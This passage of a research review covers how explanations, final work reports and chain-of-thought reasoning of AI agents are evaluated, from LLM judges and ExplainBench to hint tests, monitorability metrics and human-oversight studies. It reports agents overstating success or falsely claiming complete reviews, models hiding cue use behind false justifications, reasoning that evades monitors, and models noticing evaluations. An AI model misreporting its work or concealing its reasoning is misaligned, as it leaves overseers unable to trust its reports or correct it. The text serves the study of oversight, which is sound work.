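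When nearly all the narratives are good, two raters who accept almost everything will agree most of the time by chance, so 94% agreement is unimpressive. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is unstable here because it depends on a handful of rejections. Negative recall, the share of the narratives rejected by the person that the judge also rejects, shows more directly whether the judge can find bad narratives.

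Something similar happened when Vineis and colleagues asked whether narratives matched their source reports. People and the judge agreed on 94% of 63 narratives, but κ_w was −0.09, and the judge missed all three narratives that people rejected. The results for the other criteria were:

| Criterion | Agreement | κ_w | Negative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 74% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 (88%) |
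| Complete | 79% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Well written | 84% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Good overall | 67% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 (33%) |

On overall quality, the judge failed to reject two-thirds of the narratives that people rejected. It did worst on direct narratives, rating 83% of them positively, while people rated 22% positively (31% including three narratives that the judge did not rate). Vineis and colleagues suggest that people and the judge may weigh fluency, apparent completeness and evidence differently.

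The judge did much better at finding unfaithful narratives, for which it had the pipeline's structured report as a reference. But negative recall ignores false alarms, and the published percentages imply that there were 20. The judge rejected 34 narratives as unfaithful, and people had accepted 20 of them:

| Narrative | Accepted by people | Of these, rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 32 | 1 (3%) |
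| Prompted report | 27 | 12 (44%) |
| Direct narrative | 11 | 7 (64%) |

The full pipeline's narratives had an advantage because the pipeline wrote them from the same report that the judge used as its reference. The judge could mark a direct narrative as unfaithful for mentioning something true that the report left out. The judge is useful for flagging narratives for a person to check, but it shouldn't be used to decide which method is more faithful. A fairer test would use the human-made reports that already exist for these traces as the reference.

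When Vineis and colleagues ran the judge on the larger set, it rated the full pipeline above direct narratives, as people had, though often by less. People scored the pipeline 0.85 points higher on completeness, while the judge scored it 0.07 points higher and gave tied scores on 395 of 417 traces. Vineis and colleagues accept that the judge's completeness scores cannot replace human ratings.

Other studies suggest that a judge's performance depends on what it is given to read. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small model reviewed software fixes that each left out something important. Given only the code changes, it accepted all nine. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared two ways of scoring papers written by AI research agents. An LLM judge read the papers, and a program searched the agents' files for the papers' numbers. Across nine agents, the two sets of scores had a correlation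 of only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. The program is also imperfect, since it certifies only about a third of the numbers that can be traced.

### Testing an explanation by asking questions

*ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an agent's explanation of a software fix and asks it multiple-choice questions about the bug and the fix, instead of asking a judge for its opinion. A good explanation should contain enough accurate information for the model to answer correctly.

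They used 297 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and took each explanation from the agent's final step. Each explanation faces four types of question:

| | Whole program | Single function |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | What should the program do once the bug is fixed? | What did the developers want this function to do differently? |
| **Effect** | What happens to a test before and after the agent's fix? | Which value in this function does the agent's fix change? |

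The answers to the intent questions come from the developers' own fix, and the answers to the effect questions come from running the agent's code. Every question also has the option "Explanation insufficient to answer", which lets the researchers separate vague explanations from wrong ones. The explanation score is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four types:

S = (1/4) Σ_d (c_d / 297)

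where c_d is the number of correct answers to questions of type d. The reader was GPT-5-mini, which Pan and colleagues chose because a stronger model might work out the answers without the explanation. As a check, they gave it blank explanations, and it scored zero. The standard error of the scores over five repeats was below 0.01, and an even smaller model ranked the agents in the same order. Two of the researchers also answered 40 of the questions, and the agreement between people and the model had a kappa of 0.7.

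The agents ranked differently on explaining fixes than on fixing bugs. Of the five tested, OpenHands gave the best explanations but ranked fourth at fixing bugs. Refact's explanations ranked second. Trae-agent, which fixed the most bugs, ranked fourth on explanations, ahead of only mini-SWE-agent. All five scored higher on questions about the whole program than on questions about single functions.

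Some of the ranking probably reflects whether the scaffold requires an explanation. OpenHands must write a summary of what it did before it can submit its work. Trae-agent's submission tool has no field for a summary, and the agent's explanations were often short or missing. Pan and colleagues did not test the effect of adding one, though the experiment would be easy to run.

Wrong explanations were usually too optimistic. When a fix did not work, the model that read the explanation still predicted 79% of the time that the test would pass. In one case, a program should have reported an error when a list of directories included a particular directory, but it failed to do so if the entry was stored in a different format. The agent changed an unrelated check for duplicates. It wrote in its explanation that all 59 tests had passed and that the issue was "completely resolved", but the bug was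 still there.

The 79% depends on the reader as well as the explanations, because a more sceptical model might not have believed such claims. A working developer could also run the code. Finding out what people do with explanations requires separate studies.

Pan and colleagues also built an agent that checks explanations by running tests before and after the fix, then corrects them or adds evidence. It raised the scores of all five agents, by 10.9% on average, and cost about $0.05 per explanation. Its tests resemble the benchmark's own questions, which probably helped raise the scores. But the researchers read 60 of the revised explanations and found that the most common addition described how the code behaved before and after the fix, which a developer would want to know anyway.

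### Checking agents' closing summaries against their logs

Coding agents usually end their work with a summary, which may be the only account the user reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports sampled from separate sessions, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than independent labelling. The rate is per report, and longer reports have more chances to include such a claim.

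To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69% of them. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. People are more likely to notice failures like this than to notice that an agent ran its tests on an old version of the code, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of false claims in general.

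*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, also found that false reports tended to be optimistic. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 that described partial completion or failure. Four of the six false reports about newly built agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

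*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes claims about actions from claims about outcomes. If the airline's agent says it rebooked the customer, a reader can check this against the tool call at step 6. If it says she paid the right price, the reader would need a logged step that verified the price, and there isn't one. Such steps were often missing from the cases the researchers coded by hand.

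Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report the scope of their review, a claim that software can check almost completely. Software used the logs to list the files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model. An LLM judge then compared the agent's account with this list, so the judge only had to interpret what the agent claimed.

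In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The table shows three of the 12 models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of a complete review | Gap not mentioned | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 96% |
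| All 12 models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 80% |

Grok-4.6 is the most reliable of the 12 agents if only false claims count, but it drops to fifth and Claude Opus 5 ranks first if silence counts too. Counting silence seems right because the prompts asked the agents how they had scoped their reviews. The models from large developers each ran in their developer's own software, so the differences between them may be partly due to the software.

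Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

Software can also check broader claims, but less reliably. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of false claim they identified. On 419 reports, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model without this guidance. The same team defined the categories and labelled the reports, so the detector may do less well against another team's labels.

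These checks can show that a report is false, but not that the agent lied. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent reporting that all tests passed when the log shows a failure. The report is false, but calling it dishonest would also require evidence that the agent had judged that not all tests passed when it wrote the report. Without that evidence, the verdict on honesty is inconclusive.

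### What counts as faithful

These studies all deal with what happened in a run or what it achieved, and leave the causes of the agent's behaviour to tests of stated reasoning. Even so, they set different standards:

| Study | What the account must match | Whether leaving something out counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vineis and colleagues | A person's reconstruction of the trace | Yes, if it is relevant |
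| Pan and colleagues | The intended behaviour and what the code does when run | Yes, if the reader then can't answer |
| Yang and colleagues | The conversation and tool records before the report | No, only claims count |
| *AgentSWE* | The agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received | No, and the records must contradict a claim |
| Smyth and colleagues | The files that the agent opened | Yes, if the review was incomplete |

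The written narrative of the airline run, which included the $90 charge but left out the waiver, would get different results under these standards. Everything in it happened, so it would pass the tests used by *AgentSWE* and by Yang and colleagues. It would fail both if it added that $90 was the correct price. Under the standard used by Vineis and colleagues, the missing waiver should count against it, but a rating of "partially agree" would still count as positive. An ExplainBench-style test might include a question about what the customer should have paid. A model given only the narrative would probably answer $90, and the narrative would fail.

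## Testing whether stated reasoning can be relied on

The events in the airline log cannot show whether the agent overlooked the fee waiver or misread it. The agent's stated reasoning can settle the question only if it is faithful, which here means that it accurately reflects what caused the agent to quote $90.

### A report by the model

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. It produces each token in a forward pass, a single run of the input through the network, and the log keeps the token but not the computation. The model reads this text when it produces later tokens, so the text can shape the answer, but the model can also use information that it never writes down. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that describing every influence would mean transcribing the entire forward pass,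 so they ask only that the reasoning mention the key factors. A log of stated reasoning is therefore the model's own report, so links taken from it count as declared rather than recorded.

Researchers test such reports by changing something and observing the effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) changed the reasoning itself, for example by adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. In the airline run, a researcher could change the $60 in the agent's reasoning to $80 and let the agent continue. If the agent then quoted $110, it was using that sentence, but if it still quoted $90, the sentence probably had little effect. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

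Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed the question instead. Bürger and colleagues cite this study among those in which a hint or bias strongly influenced a model's answer but rarely appeared in its reasoning. The two designs test different things, because an agent could pass the first test by following its written sum exactly and still never write down why it included the fee.

### The hint test

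A typical hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "I think the answer is A."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The score is

F = m / s

where s is the number of switches and m is the number of those in which the reasoning mentions the cue. Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, the model switches on 60, and its reasoning mentions the cue in 15 of those. The score is 15/60, or 25%. The other 140 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the cue affected them.

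Step 4 usually needs an LLM judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a keyword search can mislead, because a model may repeat a hint without using it.

Step 3 has a weakness too. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of the 60 switches might have happened without the cue. Bürger and colleagues correct for this by asking the same question many times, with and without the cue:

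R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

M = min(1, v / R)

Here p₁ is how often the model gives the target answer with the cue, and p₀ is how often it does without it. R is the smallest share of the target answers that the cue must have influenced, v is the share of those answers whose reasoning names the cue as an influence, and M is the score.

A more careful airline agent might quote $90 in only 15% of reruns of step 5. If a researcher adds a clerk's note that the standard fee applies and the agent then quotes $90 in 60% of reruns, R is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.60, or 75%. If the reasoning mentions the note in 30% of the $90 quotes, M is 0.30/0.75, or 40%.

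This score may be too high, because the note may also have influenced quotes that would have been $90 anyway. If it influenced all the $90 quotes, the reasoning disclosed the influence 30% of the time, not 40%. A model could also get a perfect score by naming everything in its input as an influence, as Bürger and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also can't show which of the $90 quotes the note caused, so a developer who has one complaint and the log of that run can't use the score to determine what happened.

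### What hint tests have found

The best-known results for reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, come from a study Anthropic published in April 2025. According to Exame's news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when the models used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the cues.

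These rates may still be an improvement on older models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were much more faithful than non-reasoning models. That comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The clerk's note might lead the agent to write "the $60 fee applies", which would be a real step towards the quote even if the agent never cited the note. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the mention test had rejected. A developer could find the wrong fee from the agent's sentence, but an auditor tracing the error's source would need the note.

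Another objection is that the questions are too easy. If a model can answer without reasoning, it may write the reasoning afterwards to justify its answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the earlier failures, and that reasoning becomes readable when the model needs it to solve the task.

Bürger and colleagues used hard prediction tasks to test whether stated reasoning can be relied on. In one task, a model chooses among 10 thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and compared the answers. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of being correct when forced to answer at once. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning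 almost never named either as an influence.

The researchers then inserted the fact into reasoning that the model had written without it, at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the original effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Both facts seem to have influenced the answer mainly by shaping the reasoning as the model wrote it.

This is good evidence that necessary reasoning can still leave out important influences. The judge's labels agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time, and the researchers checked a sample of the reasoning behind every failure they report. But the largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that an influence becomes visible once a model has to spend many consecutive tokens working on it.

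### From faithfulness to monitorability

Nobody can observe the full causes of an answer, so many researchers now ask whether a reader can use the stated reasoning to predict something checkable. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior. The monitor is usually another language model, although studies with people use a related test called counterfactual simulatability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls monitoring of stated reasoning promising but imperfect, and warns that changes in how developers build models could make it stop working.

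OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three families of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced:

| Family | What the researcher does | Equivalent question about the airline run |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Makes a controlled change, such as adding a hint | Did the clerk's note influence the quote? |
| Process | Sets a task with few valid solution paths | Which fees did the agent add up? |
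| Outcome property | Sets a task in which a grader can measure a property of the output | Did the agent charge more than the fees in force? |

OpenAI summarises the results with a metric called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that catches 80% of overcharges and clears 90% of correct charges scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the square root of this product, called g-mean, for its outcome tests. The first monitor would score 0.85 on that scale, so readers need to check which version a study uses.

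In the intervention tests, a corrected score like M replaces the true positive rate. The true negative rate is harder to establish. If the clerk's note is present and the agent quotes an amount other than $90, the note may still have influenced the agent by pushing it towards a different wrong amount. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave the true negative rate out of their score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises the related problem that the metric excludes cases where the cue affects the reasoning but not the final outcome.

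The choice of cases can also inflate a score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes every question on which the cue had a positive measured effect, however small. Suppose the target answer rises from 60% to 62%. R is then about 3%, so a model that names the cue in only 5% of its answers gets the maximum score. Bürger and colleagues require a rise of more than eight percentage points, which reduces this problem but excludes cases where the cue has a weak influence.

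### Legibility and coverage

Intervention tests need many reruns. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a check that takes less compute because it needs only existing reasoning and an LLM judge. The judge scores legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, which must be in the same language as the prompt. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same output.

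They score only correct answers to hard questions, because a model that is out of its depth may write confused reasoning for reasons unrelated to transparency. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they converted the scores to percentages:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
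| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Emmons and colleagues tested the judge by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Legibility fell to between 0% and 50% when they encoded the reasoning or rewrote it in an invented language, and coverage fell when they deleted important steps, so the judge can detect obvious damage. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead gave similar results, though a judge from another developer would have been a stronger check. The researchers accept that the scores may overestimate monitorability, because nobody yet knows all the ways reasoning can become illegible or incomplete outside benchmarks.

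Every score is above 95%, so the measure is more useful for detecting a future decline than for ranking models. High coverage also doesn't mean that the reasoning includes what influenced the model. DeepSeek R1 has a coverage of 98% here but mentioned the hint only 39% of the time in Anthropic's hint test. The tasks differed, but both results could hold on the same task, since reasoning can include every step of a derivation and still omit the hint that suggested the answer.

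The agent's sum of $60 plus $30 in the airline run would probably get full marks for legibility, but the method would exclude the run because the quote was wrong. A developer who wants to understand failures would first have to validate the two scores on failed runs.

### How much the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much any monitor could gain from reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest. The gain δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. They prove that

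0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If it is 0.005 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound is loose, however. For a yes-or-no property, the best prompt-only monitor is right at least half the time, so the gain can never exceed 50 points, and the formula adds nothing once the information reaches 0.125 nats.

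A second result helps to explain why necessary reasoning can be unhelpful:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is all the information the reasoning gives about the output, but only the first term on the right concerns the property the monitor is meant to detect. If the airline agent reasons at length about which Saturday seat to book but writes nothing about fees, its reasoning helps predict the booking but not the overcharge. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, which is consistent with what Bürger and colleagues found by experiment.

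Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. An information gap means that the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do, for instance because it doesn't interpret "the usual fee" as $60. An elicitation error means that the monitor would misjudge the property being monitored even if it were given the agent's output. It might correctly predict that the agent will charge $90 but miss that the waiver makes this wrong. A monitor that better matches the agent would help close the information gap, while a more capable or better instructed one would help reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem in current models.

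The analysis assumes that the property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, so it is better suited to questions about what an agent did than to questions about why the agent did it, which hint tests address.

### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of what to read

In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the company states that the model's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results for monitors that read different parts of the record:

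| What the monitor reads | General result | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | Weakest | Higher |
| Reasoning | Much better than actions alone | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Both | Much better than actions alone | Lower at most output lengths |

As Guan and colleagues had found, monitorability generally improved as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two others. In those two, a change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

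Comparing reasoning of equal length helps explain the decline, but it understates the problem for people who rely on Astra's logs, because users choose a reasoning effort, not a length. At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

Some of the smaller differences reflect faults in the tests. In an environment that checks whether the agent got consent before acting, OpenAI's manual review found that most of the missed cases were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Sometimes the user's approval came in a later message that the reasoning-only monitor did not have access to. In the same environment, Astra's advantage when the monitor was given only actions came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

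GPT-5.6 Sol also monitored both models. Anwar and colleagues show that the information gap disappears when a monitor uses the agent's own model to predict the agent's outputs, so Sol's own reasoning may have been easier for it to interpret than Astra's. Repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would show whether this affected the comparison.

Giving the monitor more to read does not always help. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The number of logs and the reason for the difference are unknown, so this result does not outweigh those from OpenAI's broader suite, but a plausible justification might lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion. AISI suggests that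 models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Later reports predict further decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several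 properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

The first proxy has already changed a lot. AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on maths problems, when solving them without written reasoning, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve by how long they would take a person. As the time horizon without written reasoning grows, models need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks.

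The second proxy is harder to interpret. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared it with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the control task and the type of monitorability test. All of these measures can fail when a model tries to evade its monitor.

### Agent tasks and single questions

Most of this evidence comes from single questions. The hint tests, the diagnosis experiments and the legibility and coverage scores all use them, and Anwar and colleagues used short coding and maths problems. AISI's four monitorability tests of Astra were also non-agentic. OpenAI's suite includes both environments with health or science questions and environments where the model runs code or handles files.

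A single question has one block of reasoning and one answer, so a researcher can add a cue and see its effect directly. In an agent's run, the cue may arrive at step 3, influence the reasoning at step 4 and change a payment at step 6. A reader has to connect these steps, some of which may have no reasoning. Reruns also differ for reasons unrelated to the cue, which makes its effect harder to isolate. An airline therefore cannot use a 25% mention rate on exam questions to estimate how often its agent's log will show why a customer paid too much.

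The tests may also use text that outsiders never receive. Emmons and colleagues scored the models' internal reasoning rather than the summaries shown to users, and could include only models whose reasoning they could access. An auditor who has only a summary would need separate evidence that the summary keeps the information the monitor relied on.

What models write can also depend on whether they think they are being tested. Exame reports a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models said in their reasoning that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent.

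## Studies with people: do explanations help anyone do anything?

Suppose a supervisor at the airline must approve each charge before the agent takes the money. At step 5 she reads the agent's explanation of the $90 quote. A researcher could ask whether she found the explanation clear and whether she trusts it. Vineis and colleagues collected this kind of evidence by having people rate written narratives. A researcher could also record whether she approves the wrong charge, to test whether the explanation helped her decide correctly.

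In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers too often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing it for its intended purpose or with its intended audience. They write about agents that learn from rewards, often in games or simulations, but their study designs also suit agents built on language models.

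### Tasks that test an explanation

| What the person has to do | Question about the airline run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | What will the agent do after step 4? | It may be easy to guess, and it says little about a long run |
| Predict behaviour in a changed case | What would the agent charge for a business-class ticket? | The explanation may already contain the answer |
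| Find a fault | Where did the run go wrong? | More than one step may be a defensible answer |
| Decide when to step in | Should the supervisor block the $90 charge? | Someone who blocks every charge prevents every overcharge |
| Complete joint work | Does the customer get the right seat at the right price? | The team may succeed without the explanation |

Researchers can also time people on any of these tasks, though Gyevnar and Towers warn that times are very noisy. They recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or from what they already know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judge answers to science and maths problems. One group sees only the answer, while the others also see a reasoning trace, a summary of the reasoning or an argument that the answer is correct. Participants lose $0.25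 of their bonus for each wrong judgment, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Predicting behaviour in a changed case is the basis of counterfactual simulatability, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then infers what the model would do with a different input. If the explanation gives no basis for an answer, the case counts as "unsimulatable". Precision is then

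P = c / n

where n is the number of changed cases for which the person can infer an answer and c is the number of those in which the model behaves as inferred. Suppose the agent explains that economy tickets carry a $60 change fee plus any difference in price. The supervisor considers ten other bookings. Two are business-class, so she can't tell what the agent would charge. If she is right about six of the other eight, precision is 75%. The measure's other part, generality, concerns how far the explanation extends to unseen cases. An explanation that covered only moves to a Saturday would be less general.

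An explanation can be precise even if the agent behaves badly. If the agent wrote that it never applies waivers, the supervisor could predict its overcharges perfectly, which is what she needs to do.

The supervisor might also have predicted most of the charges without reading anything. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people predict the model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation. If the supervisor was right 70% of the time before seeing the explanation and 75% after, it added only five points.

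### Appropriate reliance

A supervisor relies on the agent appropriately if she accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. In this invented example, she reviews 100 quotes, 20 of which are wrong:

| Agent's quote | Her decision | Name | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
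| Correct | Accept | Appropriate reliance | 70 | 80 |
| Correct | Reject | Under-reliance | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accept | Over-reliance | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong | Reject | Appropriate reliance | 12 | 2 |

She makes 82 correct decisions either way, but with explanations she lets through 18 wrong charges instead of 8. Researchers who reported only her accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

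*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest of the recent agent studies, with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or repaying a credit card, and then carried it out. Participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action. They all said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality grade or distrusted one with a lower grade.

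Three of the original plans had the top grade and three did not, so a person who trusted everything would score 0.50. The four groups averaged between 0.50 and 0.51. In the two groups that could not edit plans, the published scores imply that participants trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, 87% of the time.

However, the measure is somewhat unfair to these participants. For the credit-card task, the flawed plan still led to a correct result for 72% to 78% of them, so trusting it was reasonable. For the travel task, the plan had the top grade, but the assistant then usually chose the wrong itinerary. The currency task gives the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan combined two transactions into one step and never worked unless someone edited it, but 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it.

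### Finding errors in a trace

Several teams have tested whether a better display helps people read a run. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants took an average of 90 seconds with the new display to answer each question about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds with the agent's standard dashboard (p = 0.023). In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 participants studied ten traces from real coding sessions, either as diagrams or in the coding tool's own log view. The paper concludes that the diagrams helped people understand the traces and locate errors more effectively and quickly.

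Looking up a fact in a trace is easier than noticing that something is wrong, though. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied the harder task with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used the unmodified agent. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

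The log could also mislead people. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Even a clearer display of the log would not have revealed the mistake.

In the second study, 12 participants judged finished runs using three kinds of hand-made summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a text with citations justified its answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did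 badly. The process in the airline run also looks reasonable, since the agent checked the booking, the fees and the flights before quoting a price.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages and averages:

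| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They accepted as many wrong answers as before and felt more confident about them.

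Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to reject a wrong answer, and 0.85 for confidence when accepting one. The 95% confidence interval for the last effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the rise in confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The interval for time includes zero, so there may be no effect on time.

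The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based the display on the trace, so it showed a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

### Where confidence and performance part

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same overconfidence in people who worked with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks missed. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

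Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

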